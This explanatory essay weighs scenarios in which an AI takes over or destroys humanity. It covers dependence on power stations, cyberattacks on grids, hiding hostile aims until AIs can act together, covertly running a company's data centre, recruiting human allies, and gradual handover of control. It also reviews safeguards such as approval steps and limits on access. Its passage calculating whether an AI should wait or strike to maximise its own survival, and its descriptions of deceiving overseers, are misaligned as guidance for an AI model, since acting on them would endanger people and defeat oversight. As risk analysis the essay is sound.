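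An AI could also cause human extinction but not survive it, because the power stations it relied on would soon stop without people to run them. This would require much less physical capacity than the last row of the table describes.

A commenter on *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* imagines an AI that first rules a country secretly through human puppets and then has robots built there. The commenter thinks the AI would be most vulnerable while the robots were being built, when other countries could still attack it. If the number of robots started small and doubled every year, this period would last a decade or more.

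### Whether dependence would hold an AI back

An AI that needs people to run its power stations has a reason not to kill them. How much this restrains it depends on how long it expects to last. Suppose an AI could kill everyone today, but would then have only a chance *s* of keeping itself running. If it waits *T* years, machines will be able to replace people completely, but each year there is a chance *h* that someone discovers its plans and shuts it down. Waiting gives it a better chance of survival if

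(1 − *h*)^*T* > *s*.

If *s* is 5%, *h* is 10% and *T* is ten years, waiting gives the AI a 35% chance, so it should wait. If *h* is 50%, waiting gives it a 0.1% chance, and it would do better to strike immediately. AI companies replace their models often, so an AI might well expect to be gone long before machines could replace people. It would have more reason to wait if it expected its successors to share its aims.

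All this assumes that the AI plans ahead and wants to survive. Dependence on people would not restrain an AI that could achieve its goal with a single act, that underestimated how much it needed them, or that was following the orders of someone who wanted mass destruction.

An AI could depend on people and still rule them. Slave owners depended on the people they enslaved for nearly all their physical work, but this gave enslaved people very little power over their owners.

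### Luuk's six conditions

Luuk breaks down the standard story of a sudden AI catastrophe into six conditions: capability, knowledge, learning speed, access, sufficiency and misuse. A superintelligent AI has to exist. It must already have the critical knowledge or be able to learn it fast, and then it must quickly gain access to something catastrophic. Its knowledge and access together must be sufficient to cause the catastrophe, and it must misuse them soon. In short, a fast catastrophe follows from

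capability **and** (knowledge **or** fast learning) **and** fast access **and** sufficiency **and** fast misuse.

"Fast" means minutes to a couple of weeks, and "slow" means months to years. Greater intelligence guarantees only the first condition. The last condition concerns the AI's goals, and Luuk mostly assumes it holds in order to study the others.

Multiplying the probabilities of the four conditions would understate the chance that all of them are met. At 50% each, the result would be about 6%, but the probabilities are not independent, because a system clever enough to meet the first condition would also be better at learning and at breaking into things. An AI could also try many targets. Luuk gives no probabilities, and points out that the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since a catastrophe could also happen by accident or more slowly.

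Luuk describes three routes through these conditions. On one, a system that can cause a catastrophe already exists, and the AI only has to get past a narrow barrier to use it. Such barriers can be very narrow. A nuclear war could have started without any new technology in 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided that it was a false alarm.

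Another route is purely digital. The AI can test its ideas at computer speed and needs no physical action to reach the system it is targeting. Luuk's examples include rapid financial transfers and changes to cloud computing systems made with someone's login details.

On the last route, the AI has to invent a new physical technology, such as a replicator. The full experimental bottleneck applies only to this route. Learning from experiments takes months or years, which rules out a fast catastrophe. A slow catastrophe is still possible if nobody notices the experiments or understands what they are for, so the bottleneck protects people mainly by giving them time to notice.

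Luuk also assumes that once an AI gains access, it will keep that access for as long as needed. Attacks on real equipment show that keeping access is often the hard part.

### Machinery that is already online

Power grids, factories, pipelines and vehicles contain huge numbers of actuators that accept commands over a network. On 23 December 2015, attackers remotely cut off power from three regional electricity companies in Ukraine, and about 225,000 customers lost power for one to six hours. Crews drove to the substations and restored it by hand, but the companies' control systems were still not fully working two months later. The attackers had been inside the companies' networks for at least six months before the attack. A year later, another attack blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour.

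Other attacks did more damage or caused longer disruptions. Stuxnet, a malicious program that researchers discovered in 2010, probably destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant, even though the plant's control systems had no internet connection. Iran replaced the centrifuges within months. In 2021 criminals attacked the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut down the pipeline as a precaution, and it stayed shut for five days.

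In the attacks on Ukraine's power grid, skilled hackers spent months preparing to cause outages that lasted hours. An AI that was better at hacking would shorten the preparation. It could also attack many more places at once, which may matter more, because recovery depends on how many people can go and fix the equipment. If ten crews each need an hour per substation, they can restore 30 substations in three hours, but 3,000 would take them more than 12 days.

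A software failure in July 2024 gives some idea of this problem. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within about an hour and a half, but technicians had to repair many of the computers in person, and some companies took days to recover.

Recovery is also much slower if an attack destroys equipment. Crews can switch a substation back on in minutes, but a new large transformer can take more than a year to arrive.

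Long power cuts kill people. During a winter storm in February 2021, more than 4.5 million homes and businesses in Texas lost power, and the state counted 246 deaths. A longer outage across a whole continent could kill far more. Past attacks don't show how bad a deliberate outage could be, because the governments behind some of them may have held back for fear of retaliation.

But none of these events gave anyone lasting power. The attackers who cut off electricity in Ukraine couldn't make the crews obey them. A blackout large enough to cripple a country could also shut down an AI's own computers once their backup generators ran out of fuel, so the AI might gain more by threatening an attack than by carrying one out.

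In the comments on one of Lee's articles in Understanding AI, a reader suggested quieter uses of connected systems. An AI that had infected an Amazon warehouse could send any item anywhere without the workers knowing, because they already pick and pack items as a machine directs. An AI inside a navigation service could create traffic jams or keep people away from polling stations. Someone replied that it was hard to see how traffic jams and swarms of toy drones would add up to taking over the world. The first reader answered that an AI's goal might only be to influence human affairs to its advantage. These examples make subtle interference plausible, but an AI trying to rule would still need a way to deal with people who disobeyed.

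Weapons are more useful than power grids for gaining lasting power. In another exchange in the comments, someone advises against connecting nuclear weapons to the internet. When asked what would happen if the AI persuaded a crazy person to fire them, the reply is to keep crazy people away from them too. That is sensible, but Petrov's case shows that a sane person with false information could also be dangerous.

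### Karnofsky's population of AIs

GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky argues in the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AIs could defeat humanity without bodies, new physics or superhuman intelligence, because there could be so many of them.

Training an AI takes far more computing than running it, so a company that has trained one can use the same chips to run many copies. Suppose training takes 10^30 calculations and each copy needs 10^14 per second. The computing used for training could then run about 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky, building on earlier work by Cotra, estimates several hundred million, more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces. Each copy could do anything a skilled person can do remotely, and together they could earn money to rent more chips.

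Karnofsky compares advanced AIs to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. He thinks people would be right to worry about those humans, and so should worry about AIs too.

The numbers are very uncertain. If each copy needed ten times as much computing, there would be 30 million of them, which would still be a formidable workforce. The argument therefore depends less on the exact figure than on whether the AIs would work together and could get hold of physical resources.

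Karnofsky accepts that people could attack or switch off the relatively few places where most of the chips are. The AIs would therefore need a "headquarters", a property where they could safely run computers and factories. They might have human allies buy or rent one, or secretly use a company's data centre while appearing to work for the company. They might make a deal with a government, or defend some territory with drones they already operated. Once they had enough weapons and allies, other governments might hesitate to attack them, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today.

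Lee found it especially hard to accept this argument's claim that the AIs would build enough military equipment to overpower civilisation. He imagines an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million remote workers. To build a large factory in most rich countries, it would need a permit, and the local authorities would want to meet the chief executive. The factory's workers would realise they were making killer robots, and some would tell the government. On a remote island, the AI would have to build ports and airports first, and the US government would probably notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops could make plenty of light weapons, but Lee thinks winning a global war also takes heavy equipment.

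This is a strong objection to the scenario in which an AI builds an army in secret. The comparison with small countries also supports Lee, since North Korea needed a whole state and decades of work to build nuclear weapons. But Lee says much less about an AI that has a government as its ally or already operates an army's drones, and Karnofsky's argument allows for both. A reply to Karnofsky, *analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, tentatively criticises his account for leaving out geopolitics and the messiness of real events.

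### Lee on resources and institutions

In *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for Understanding AI, Lee calls the step from intelligence to physical power the weakest part of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. He says chess is a misleading comparison because both players start with equal forces, so a small difference in skill can decide the game, whereas an AI that wanted to take over the world would start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies.

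Lee uses the Second World War as an example. Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard helped build the atomic bomb, and Alan Turing helped break German codes, but none of them gained much political power. Their discoveries strengthened Roosevelt, Churchill and Truman, who could mobilise the people and materials needed to use those discoveries.

The example shows that an important discovery doesn't automatically give power to the person who makes it. It is weaker evidence about a discoverer who wanted power, because these scientists wanted the Allies to win. They also couldn't copy themselves or take over the factories. Generals have been more dangerous to their governments. In Chile in 1973, the armed forces overthrew the elected president they were supposed to obey, and they succeeded because they had the weapons, not because they were cleverer. This supports Lee's view that power rests on physical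 resources and on institutions that people obey, but it also shows that letting an AI run an army would be unsafe.

A commenter on Lee's earlier article makes a similar point about Europeans in North America, who brought guns with them and would have needed decades to make any from scratch. But Europeans also relied on local help. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with several hundred soldiers and defeated the Aztecs with the help of tens of thousands of their enemies. Disease also contributed heavily to the Aztecs' defeat. An AI might likewise seek help from people who already had weapons and a grievance.

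Allies don't always obey, though. The New Atlantis' *AI Can't Beat Stupid* points out that even Vladimir Putin needs other people to carry out his wishes, and that getting them to do it is not simple. An AI that relied on human soldiers would have the same difficulty.

Lee also expects people to have AI on their side. He says someone playing against the best chess program has about a 50/50 chance of winning if they run their own copy and play the moves it recommends. The relevant comparison is therefore between the best AI and humans advised by the second-best. Lee thinks rival companies will usually be only months behind, and that people will be able to give copies of a leading model different goals.

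Replying to a similar argument about a balance of power between companies and governments, Karnofsky says that if the AIs want different things from people and are willing to cooperate with each other, what matters is how their total number and resources compare with those of humans. Both men could be right, since AIs would be a very good defence if they were loyal but could sabotage it from inside if they weren't. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether most AIs would side with people, and measuring robots or factories can't settle that.

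### Narayanan and Kapoor on capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor generalise Lee's view. In a 2025 essay quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they split intelligence into *capability* and *power*, and reject the idea that superintelligent AI would make human labour unnecessary. According to *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, people who worry about superintelligence tend to assume that a more capable system will be more powerful, while Narayanan and Kapoor think this depends on institutions, incentives and regulation.

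Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), argues that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI. A system that improved its own design would become more capable, but it would not gain customers, permits or an army by doing so. AI's benefits and harms occur when people deploy it, so companies and governments have many chances to intervene. They argue that people can control AI without first giving it the right goals, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

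Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI will not do much better than trained human teams at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right, an AI would find it hard to gain power through reasoning or persuasion alone. Scott Alexander objects that there is no reason to expect evolution to have brought humans close to the limit of these abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that human ability comes largely from tools, and that people will have AI tools as well.

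*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI an ordinary tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs. A reply to *AI as Normal Technology* from the technology publisher O'Reilly agrees with much of that essay but argues that it says too little about the risks of AI acting at enormous scale and speed.

Capability is different from power, and many takeover stories don't explain how an AI would turn one into the other. But this distinction doesn't show that people will keep power. People can use the many points of control that Narayanan and Kapoor describe only if they keep them, and they may have good commercial and military reasons to give them up.

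### When people hand over the machines

AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* distinguishes between superhuman AI destroying humanity rapidly and gradually accumulating power and resources. In the gradual scenario, the AI needs almost no physical capacity at the start, because people build the robots and weapons and connect the AI to them.

In roughly the scenario Karnofsky expects by default, companies run huge numbers of AIs because it is profitable, and use them to make business decisions, drive vehicles and perhaps fly military aircraft. The AIs mostly behave well, apart from scattered incidents, and their numbers keep growing. If they have hostile aims, they wait until they can act together. Karnofsky thinks warning signs might not be enough, because the AIs could start fighting suddenly, as people sometimes do in civil wars and revolutions.

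A handover also makes human disobedience less of an obstacle. Tyrants need soldiers, police and clerks, who sometimes refuse to carry out orders. Daniel Kokotajlo says in an interview that whoever controls all the AIs in future "does not need humans". He imagines one to five companies, each running a million copies of one to three of its best AIs, so that about ten minds decide almost everything. The rulers might be the AIs themselves or the few people they obey.

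*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) argues that AI systems short of superintelligence can be hard to control if people use enough of them or connect them to important decisions. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) likewise concludes that people can lose some control to AI far below that level, and that this has long been possible. But losing some control is much less severe than a takeover, and people have often regained it.

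The best objection to the gradual scenario is that people would have years to stop it. A government that dislikes how its AI-run drones behave can ground them. But each handover of control to AI can make the next one harder to reverse. Ukraine restored its power in hours because the equipment still had manual switches and the companies still had crews who knew how to use them. A company that trusted its software completely might have got rid of both to save money. An army might keep human pilots longer, but it would be reluctant to ground its drones while a rival kept flying its own.

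On the gradual route, therefore, how fast an AI could build robots matters less than how many existing robots and weapons people could still stop or operate without the AI's help.

### Physical access as a safeguard

Lee and Luuk both conclude that people should limit what AI can reach. Luuk expresses the reason in a simple formula. If intelligence *I*, knowledge *K* and access *A* each run from 0 to 1, then

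impact = *IKA* + *KA* + *A*.

The first term is what the AI can achieve by discovering things, the second is what it can do with known recipes, and the third is what access alone allows. If *I* is 1, *K* is 0.5 and *A* is 0.2, the impact is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.4. Halving the AI's intelligence reduces the impact to 0.35, but halving its access reduces it to 0.2.

Access comes out as the most important factor in this formula because Luuk put it in every term, and he describes the formula as an accounting device, not a measured law. The formula also leaves out the possibility that a more intelligent AI might increase its own access by hacking or persuasion.

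Luuk recommends that AI systems only give advice by default and need explicit approval to act. No single person or program should be able to complete a critical action alone. Approvals should require physical keys or a separate channel, so that an AI can't get everything it needs by deceiving one person in one conversation. Some digital actions should have mandatory delays, and regulators should audit what any AI connected to infrastructure can do. This approach, which Luuk calls putting "physics in the loop", deliberately gives digital systems some of the slowness that protects people in the physical world.

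These measures would fail if every complex system had a flaw that a superintelligence could find and use. Luuk admits that in that case, only giving AI the right goals would help. But he argues that the AI would have to find the flaw, have enough access to exploit it, and act before anyone responded, and that engineers can make each of these harder. This argument is reasonable for a power station with manual switches, but less reassuring for a system that can do irreversible harm within seconds.

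Cost is another weakness of keeping AI out of the physical world. One reader of Lee's earlier article thinks it would sacrifice so much productivity that giving AI the right goals would be cheaper. Another suggests a compromise in which repair robots take orders only from a person on site, who may control up to ten of them. If ten workers earn $30 an hour each, replacing them with ten robots and one operator on the same wage would save 90% of the wage bill. But inspectors would find it hard to tell whether a robot also had a secret internet connection. The reader who pointed this out preferred to restrict robots with human-level dexterity, which are easier to recognise. That would be much more expensive, because the robots' usefulness would depend on their dexterity.

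Luuk acknowledges that commercial pressure works against his proposals too. Companies want agents with broad permissions and have a reason to remove approval steps that slow them down. The pressure is strongest where speed is the reason for using AI. A bank can wait an hour before making an unusual transfer, but an air-defence system that waited a few minutes for approval might not stop an incoming missile.
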